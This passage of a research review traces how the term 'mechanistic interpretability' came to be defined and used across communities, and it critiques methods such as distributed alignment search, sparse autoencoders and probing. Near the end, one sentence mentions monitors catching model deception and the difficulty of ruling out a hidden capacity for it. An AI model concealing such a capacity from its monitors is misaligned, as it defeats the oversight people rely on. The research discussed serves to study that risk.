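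The four senses give different answers for work that earlier sections described:

| Case | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads (Anthropic) | Yes, unless one requires the complete path | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear probe for parts of speech (Hewitt and Liang) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Activation patching for gender bias (Vig and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
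| Attribution patching (Nanda) | Only where real patches confirm the estimate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A test of a model's answers alone | No | No | Depends on who ran it | Yes, if such tests count as interpretability |

Vig's study of gender bias meets the narrow technical definition and fails the narrow cultural one only because of its authors' background. Hewitt and Liang's probe is classified the same way as Vig's study under both cultural senses, though the probe shows only that information is available, while Vig's study shows that components affect the output. Neither cultural sense therefore indicates how strong the evidence is. The last row is a problem for the narrow cultural sense in particular, because a mechanistic researcher's study qualifies even if it never looks inside the model.

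### How well the argument holds up

Saphra and Wiegreffe count a paper as mechanistic, in the cultural sense, if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic or AI alignment community. They count it as NLP interpretability if its lead authors have close ties to the ACL's interpretability researchers. Readers can't easily check a paper's classification without knowing its lead authors' careers and contacts. The criteria also don't clearly classify people who belong to both communities, such as Geiger, and the number of such people grows every year.

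The evidence that people used the word this way is fairly thin. Saphra and Wiegreffe give examples, several of them social media posts, but no counts. Andreas's remark shows that a well-informed outsider was confused, but not how common the confusion was. Nanda's guide is better evidence because Nanda was a prominent member of the community and, even when explaining the field, relied on its culture and research taste to distinguish it.

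Their account of why NLP researchers adopted the name is more speculative. The researchers probably adopted it partly for money and students, and partly because it fitted their work. Many were already studying the insides of models, some with causal methods, and Wiegreffe's 2023 talk used the term in this descriptive way.

Their shared background in NLP interpretability also matters. They call the newcomers' goals and methods "a direct continuation of the existing field", which is about right for activation patching and steering but less so for path patching and induction heads. But their main point, that people were using one name for several things, does not depend on their background or on this claim, and writers from outside their community have accepted it.

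### A definition by type of explanation

One response to the confusion is to fix the definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reject the idea that a science is whatever its scientists do, and define the field by the kind of explanation it seeks. An explanation has to meet four conditions:

- It is about the model, meaning the network itself. Reading the reasoning that a chatbot writes out before it answers does not count, because the text comes from a larger system that includes prompts and a way of choosing each word.
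- It is ontic, which means that it refers to things that really exist in the network and not to convenient fictions.
- It is causal-mechanistic, so it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. A correlation is not enough, and neither is a statement of purpose, such as that the heart is for pumping blood.
- It is falsifiable, so evidence could show it to be wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a model. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. If two programs sort a list into the same order by different procedures, a description of one is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to the other.

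They adopt a similar test for when a pattern of activations represents some property, based on work by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to make the model misrepresent the property by patching in activations from another input. These conditions correspond well to the older experiments, since an ordinary probe tests for information, the amnesic probing of Elazar and colleagues tests for use, and activation patching can test for misrepresentation. On this account, the NLP researchers who moved from probes to interventions were moving towards a mechanistic explanation before the newer community arrived.

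The definition is clearer than common usage, but it requires explanations to have no gaps, which again excludes induction heads and much of the field's other well-known work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition also still depends partly on history. To explain why only the model counts and not the system around it, they say that the field happened to settle on such methods, and cite *Mechanistic?*. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose how people should use the term, while Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how people do use it.

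### Two views from explainable AI

The philosophers Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that explainable AI follows a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop many separate methods and match each to a situation. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model around one prediction to show which features mattered. Counterfactual explanations can tell someone who was refused a loan what would have changed the decision. Kästner and Crook accept that these methods are useful but say that no collection of them provides an understanding of how the system works as a whole. They therefore want researchers to study a trained network as biologists study an organism, by breaking a capacity into smaller functions, finding the parts that perform them and working out how the parts interact.

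Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A saliency map could highlight the label, but it would not explain why the label outweighs the fruit in CLIP's classification. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook think safety depends on such predictions, because nobody can test a system on every possible input. They point to the European Union's proposed AI Act, which would require human overseers to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of a high-risk system.

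The example is good, but it is a single case in which the mechanism happened to sit in recognisable neurons. Kästner and Crook also say that researchers have largely neglected work of this kind. That may be true of explainable AI, but NLP researchers had been asking what language models learn in general, and where they store it, since about 2016. Mechanistic interpretability therefore seems newer to readers who know only explainable AI than to those who know NLP.

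Others on the explainable AI side are much less welcoming. A forum commenter complains that Olah coined the name to get away from explanation methods with known weaknesses, and that the newer methods then kept failing in the same ways while the community ignored the literature on those failures. The first part agrees with Olah's own account, but it is a weak criticism, because his team studied weights and circuits, which saliency maps don't show, so a new name was reasonable. The complaint is stronger against later usage. Once people apply the name to probes and gradient attribution as well as to circuits, it no longer separates the new work from methods with well-known faults, and a newcomer may not realise that an old objection applies.

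Some people still use the name to make this contrast. *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, promises analyses that go beyond "traditional XAI methods". It also says that interpretability research has shifted towards language models and neglected vision, an odd shift for a field that began with image classifiers.

### The name since 2025

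The mechanistic workshop came back at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, in 2025, and again at ICML in Seoul in July 2026. The 2025 meeting drew over 600 people, roughly as many as had signed up for the first BlackboxNLP seven years earlier. Its organisers described the field more loosely each time:

- For 2024, Barez, Chan and colleagues, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, called it "the study of reverse-engineering trained neural networks".
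- For 2025, Neel Nanda (2025), in *Call for Papers Open! Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025*, invited any work that improves "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them".
- For 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, called it "the study of how neural networks function".

Everyday usage has broadened in the same way as the workshop's description, although a workshop has the added incentive of attracting submissions. By 2026 many researchers used the term for any technique that looks at a model's weights or activations to explain or predict what it does, and they called the original project of full reverse-engineering "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. Linear probes, which the 2024 organisers had listed among the competing methods to beat, are now commonly considered mechanistic. This broad technical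 sense has largely become standard. The broad cultural sense has not quite done so, since most people still wouldn't call a purely behavioural test mechanistic.

NLP researchers have meanwhile welcomed the newer methods. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2025) lists mechanistic interpretability alongside saliency and probing. At that year's meeting in Suzhou, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues ran a shared task, a contest in which teams try their methods on the same problems. They built it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues had released earlier that year. One track compared methods for finding the components and connections that drive a behaviour, and the other compared methods for locating a particular causal variable in a model. Mueller also helped organise the workshop, so people from the ACL community were now setting some of the tests for mechanistic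 work.

There is less movement in the other direction. Mechanistic researchers have published at ACL venues, including Nanda in 2023 and Syed, Rager and Conmy in 2024, with their paper on attribution patching. The ACL has also dropped the preprint restrictions that once deterred some of them. But in November 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe reported that members of the community rarely came to ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP "despite outreach", and a few papers are not enough to show that this has changed. The main mechanistic workshop has continued to be held at machine-learning conferences. It is also non-archival, meaning it does not formally publish its papers, so the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) could invite work already under review or accepted elsewhere. In principle, a researcher could present a study there and also publish it at an ACL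 conference.

The clearest sign of convergence is a 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues. Its 27 authors include Saphra, Geva, Biderman, Yanai Elazar of the amnesic probing study, and Hassan Sajjad, who has studied neurons in language models since the late 2010s. They write that scattered communities "increasingly converged under this term", and they count work from long before 2020 as part of the field's history, including Jeffrey Elman's 1991 analysis of a small language network.

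Their definition is stricter than common usage. A mechanistic analysis must examine a model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. An ordinary probe does not qualify, but it can become part of a mechanistic analysis if researchers then intervene along the direction it found. This is close to Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow technical sense. Later in the survey, though, a boxed definition omits the causal requirement and requires only that researchers examine a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. The ambiguity is unlikely to go away soon if 27 specialists who set out to make the terminology more precise still use the term in two senses.

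The survey also addresses the old disagreement about forum posts by color-coding its citations. Barez and colleagues print citations to peer-reviewed papers and books in orange, and those to preprints, technical reports, workshop papers and blog posts in green. They warn that green does not mean poor quality, only that the work has not been formally peer reviewed and calls for some caution. This lets them credit a blog post without equating it with a journal article. Papers from both communities' own workshops belong in the green group.

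The survey is weaker evidence about the communities as a whole. Barez and Geva had organised the 2024 workshop, and Saphra and Biderman had sat on its panel, so some of the same people have worked to connect the communities each time. The survey shows that researchers from the two sides can agree on a shared history and most of a definition, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues have read it or would endorse it.

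## Do mechanistic methods pass the older tests?

Once the two communities shared methods, each could criticize the other's. NLP researchers had made most of the complaints about credit, but one of the most detailed technical criticisms came from mechanistic researchers and targeted an academic method.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's whole activation, but a feature may be a direction spread across many neurons. In 2023 Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for such directions. DAS trains a direction v so that copying only the part of an activation that lies along v from one input to another changes the model's output as intended. If a is the activation to change and a′ comes from the other input, the patched activation is

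a + (a′·v − a·v)v

where v has length 1.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that such a patch can succeed even if the model makes no use of the direction. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

hidden units: (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output: 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The input reaches the output through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose x is 1, and a researcher patches from a run where x is 5. Patching the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching along the diagonal between the first two units also gives 5, because the hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses the variation in the first unit to activate the second, which never happens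 when the network runs normally.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary. They trained directions to encode the order of the names, so that a patch from a sentence with the opposite order should make the model predict the wrong name. They did this at two places in layer 8, the MLP (a block of neurons that processes each word position separately) and the residual stream (the running total of all the layers' outputs). They also repeated each patch without the part of the direction that the next set of weights ignores.

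| Patched activation | Fall in preference for the correct name | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer, but copying a single direction within it moved the model almost halfway to the wrong one. Most of that effect depended on the ignored part. The residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues present it as a case where DAS worked. They also showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a small weight edit, which may explain why other researchers could edit a fact in layers where the model did not seem to store it.

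Within weeks, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejected the word "illusion" and applied the test to the third unit of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as sound. Part of that unit's direction also has no effect on the output, and without that part the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, so a good direction fails the test. However, the remaining part is shorter than 1, and rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives 5 again. But the misleading diagonal also gives 5 after rescaling, so in this network the test doesn't distinguish the two directions, with or without rescaling.

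Wu and colleagues also thought that flipping 4.2 percent of predictions was a null result, since they had seen about 85 percent in their own work on another model. They pointed out that the preference measure can fall by half when the probability of the correct name drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 started out favouring the correct name by about 33 to 1, and because the measure is logarithmic, a 47 percent fall reduces those odds to about 6 to 1. Several components carry the name-order signal, so one that moves the preference this far matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. Wu and colleagues had a stronger objection to another experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may not have worked for any other.

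The remaining disagreement is about what counts as using a direction. Wu and colleagues regard the diagonal as a real fact about the network that can be described in more than one way. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the small example, where rotating the axes turns the diagonal into the normal route, but reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix separate components. Either way, a successful patch shows what a direction can do to the output, and showing that the model normally relies on it takes further evidence. NLP researchers had reached a similar conclusion about probes, which can detect information that a model doesn't use.

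### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a version of Adebayo's randomisation test to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of it. In one version, they redrew all the weights at random, matching the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. In another, they kept the trained word vectors and redrew the rest. A third was the model before training. As a control, they replaced every word's vector in the trained model with fresh noise, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

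An SAE has too many features for people to read, so researchers usually ask a language model to describe each one from passages that activate it. They then have a model use the description to judge whether the right words are marked in a set of passages. Heap and colleagues scored 100 features per SAE this way, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for both steps. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The trained and random versions differed more for the smallest models. This fits an earlier finding by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic that such scores distinguished trained from random one-layer networks.

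Heap and colleagues used Adebayo's design but compared scores, whereas Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations themselves, one map with another for the same image. Two SAEs can have the same score but quite different features, and the features did differ in Heap's study. In the random models, they tended to respond to one or a few particular words at every layer, while in the trained models they became less tied to single words in later layers.

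So a high average score does not prove that an SAE has found something the model learned, but the experiment does not show that the features of trained models are meaningless. The scores were probably high because random layers preserve word identity, as Zhang and Bowman had noted in their 2018 work on probes, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe. In chess models, where the input has a different structure, other researchers found that SAEs recovered far more from trained networks than from random ones.

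### Random parts in the autoencoder

A newer test leaves the language model alone and randomises part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, under three restrictions. In the first, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, the directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to where they started (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). In the third, the weights that decide which inputs activate each feature stayed random. These are their headline scores:

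| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last two rows are more damaging to SAEs than Heap's result, because they concern what people do with the features and not only how well a model can describe them. But the "partly random" SAEs still learn a lot. Every version trained the other half of the SAE, and the second restriction is quite loose. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a new direction at right angles to that starting point. That is a substantial move in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle.

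Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features; one found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, which fixes the number of active features per input, found 99.9 percent. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems to be true in language models, the fourth design found 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent, mostly the most common ones. The set-up assumes that features are independent and stored in random directions, which may not be true of real models. Still, the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features, and that its design greatly affects how many of the true features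 it finds.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

A method can also beat a random baseline and still do worse than a simpler method. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark.

Probes built on SAE features have had mixed results. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises tests of such probes by Subhash Kantamneni, Neel Nanda and colleagues, along with related work. SAEs showed promise when labels were scarce or corrupted, and they helped to find mislabelled examples, but they often failed on data unlike the training data. The paper also cites a practical success from a project called Sieve, in which researchers adjusted SAE features related to regular expressions (patterns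 for searching text) and reported beating other methods on a real code-generation task.

One reply is that these contests test SAEs on the wrong job. Someone who already knows which concept to look for, and has labelled examples, can train a probe. An SAE should be most useful to someone who does not know what the model has learned and wants a list of candidates. This is a fair point, and it makes losing at steering or detection less damaging. But it also makes the random baselines more important, because nobody has labels for an unknown concept, so researchers rely instead on the description scores that random models can match. A discovery would be more convincing if people could confirm it without the SAE. Orgad and colleagues cite a case of this kind, in which Lisa Schut and colleagues used concept vectors, rather than an SAE, to extract new concepts from a chess-playing system and then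 taught them to human players.

### From a probe to a causal claim

Researchers seem to keep making the same mistake of claiming more than their evidence supports. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims by computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. Suppose a linear probe predicts the sentiment of film reviews from a model's twelfth layer with 92 percent accuracy.

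1. **Association.** The activations in layer 12 vary with sentiment. The probe supports this claim.
2. **Intervention.** Changing the activations along the probe's direction makes the model's replies more positive or negative. To support this, someone has to change them and measure the replies.
3. **Counterfactual.** The model called this particular review negative, and would have called it positive if its representation of sentiment had been different. This is a claim about one case, with everything else held fixed.

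Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues say that ordinary patching stops at the second level, because the third requires a model of what stays fixed. This seems too strict for raw activations, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same input and change only one activation, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The problem does arise for claims about sentiment, because a change along the probe's direction may also alter the topic or tone.

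Joshi and colleagues then ran a pilot audit of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. For each claim, they compared the level the method could support with the level the wording suggested. The wording of 53.5 percent of the claims allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported, usually by one level, as when a paper calls a patching result "the circuit". When they excused phrases that may just be convention, the figure fell to 47 percent. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest rate and papers on practical applications the lowest.

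Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations with some human oversight, and seven language models, including Opus, repeated the classification from fixed instructions. Their agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the team's preset target of 0.6. The share of claims they classified as overstated ranged from 34 to 66 percent, depending on the model. The models also shared much of their training data, so their agreement may partly reflect shared tendencies.

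The coding rules are debatable too. They ignore hedges, so "may encode" counts the same as "encodes". They place "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as an association. Joshi and colleagues also misstate an older result. They write that deleting part-of-speech information barely affected BERT, but Elazar and colleagues found that it made BERT much worse at predicting words.

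Joshi and colleagues warn against using the audit as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy, since it measures only how a reader might interpret the wording. The figure of "around half" is a reasonable description of how loose the vocabulary is, but it is not the share of claims that are false.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found "activity" that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran, so some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. In its example, a BERT model with random weights processes 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the model's activation patterns correlate with sentiment, and a probe predicts sentiment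 better than chance.

The usual correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, as the paper acknowledges. A harder case is a result that is well above chance but no better than what the same method finds in a random network. The paper recommends using the random network's results as the null hypothesis, meaning what to expect if training had taught the network nothing relevant. For probes, this removed some false findings and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. The recommendation is essentially the rule that vision and NLP researchers reached in 2018 and 2019, with a formal significance test added. Researchers can also randomise only some layers or use a partly trained model, depending on which alternative they want to rule out.

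A random baseline does not help choose between incompatible explanations that fit a trained network equally well. Networks often contain redundant routes to the same answer, so removing one may change nothing, and a circuit that reproduces a behaviour may be one of many that do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of small networks that found many incompatible explanations, and work showing that causal abstraction can produce explanations even for random networks. Intervention is a stronger test than correlation, but it does not guarantee a unique explanation.

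### Useful results or complete understanding

Shared benchmarks are one response. Orgad and colleagues note that researchers had no common way to compare methods for finding circuits and causal variables until the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which BlackboxNLP used for its 2025 contest. A benchmark makes it harder to choose a favorable example, though a high score cannot show that a circuit is the only one that fits.

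A larger disagreement is about the goal. In 2025 Nanda and colleagues argued for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose a measurable task whose solution would bring a final goal such as safety closer, and judge methods by how well they do on it. This guards against the problem with description scores, because a method has to achieve something outside interpretability. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it carries over to the real one, and that knowing when it will requires some explanation of why the method works. They give the example of SAE probes that fail on unfamiliar data.

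Others, including Leo Gao, defend the ambitious goal of understanding networks completely. Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six research orientations. The case for complete understanding is strongest where people want to rule something out. A monitor that catches some deception can be useful without a full theory, but showing that a model has no hidden capacity for deception would require knowing a great deal about the rest of the model. The existence of many equally good explanations is a serious problem for the ambitious programme. Researchers pursuing it would at least have to say which differences between those explanations matter.

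Orgad and colleagues, including Saphra, Wiegreffe, Barez and Geva, have worked on both sides, and they jointly propose to judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. They want researchers to name a problem and an audience, carry out the proposed action, and beat standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning. They exempt exploratory work. A method that achieves nothing would fail this test, but passing would not show that its explanation is true. Makelov and colleagues found, for example, that editing one part of a model could change a fact that the model had not stored there.

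Lee and colleagues ask instead whether claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods, including concept bottleneck models, which are built to make their predictions through concepts that experts have chosen:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
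| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the methods meets all three standards, and the older ones do not clearly beat the newer one. The ratings are the authors' judgement, made without a scoring procedure. "Attention" presumably means reading attention weights as explanations, since causal claims about attention heads are certainly falsifiable.

Explainable AI has its own critics. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77 percent proposed a new method, while 11 percent included a study with users, although helping users is one of that community's main aims. The sample includes work on SAEs and circuits, so these figures do not describe the older tradition alone. The paper also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners,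 most of whom had used feature attribution, which includes saliency maps. Nearly a quarter either had not checked whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed that they were.
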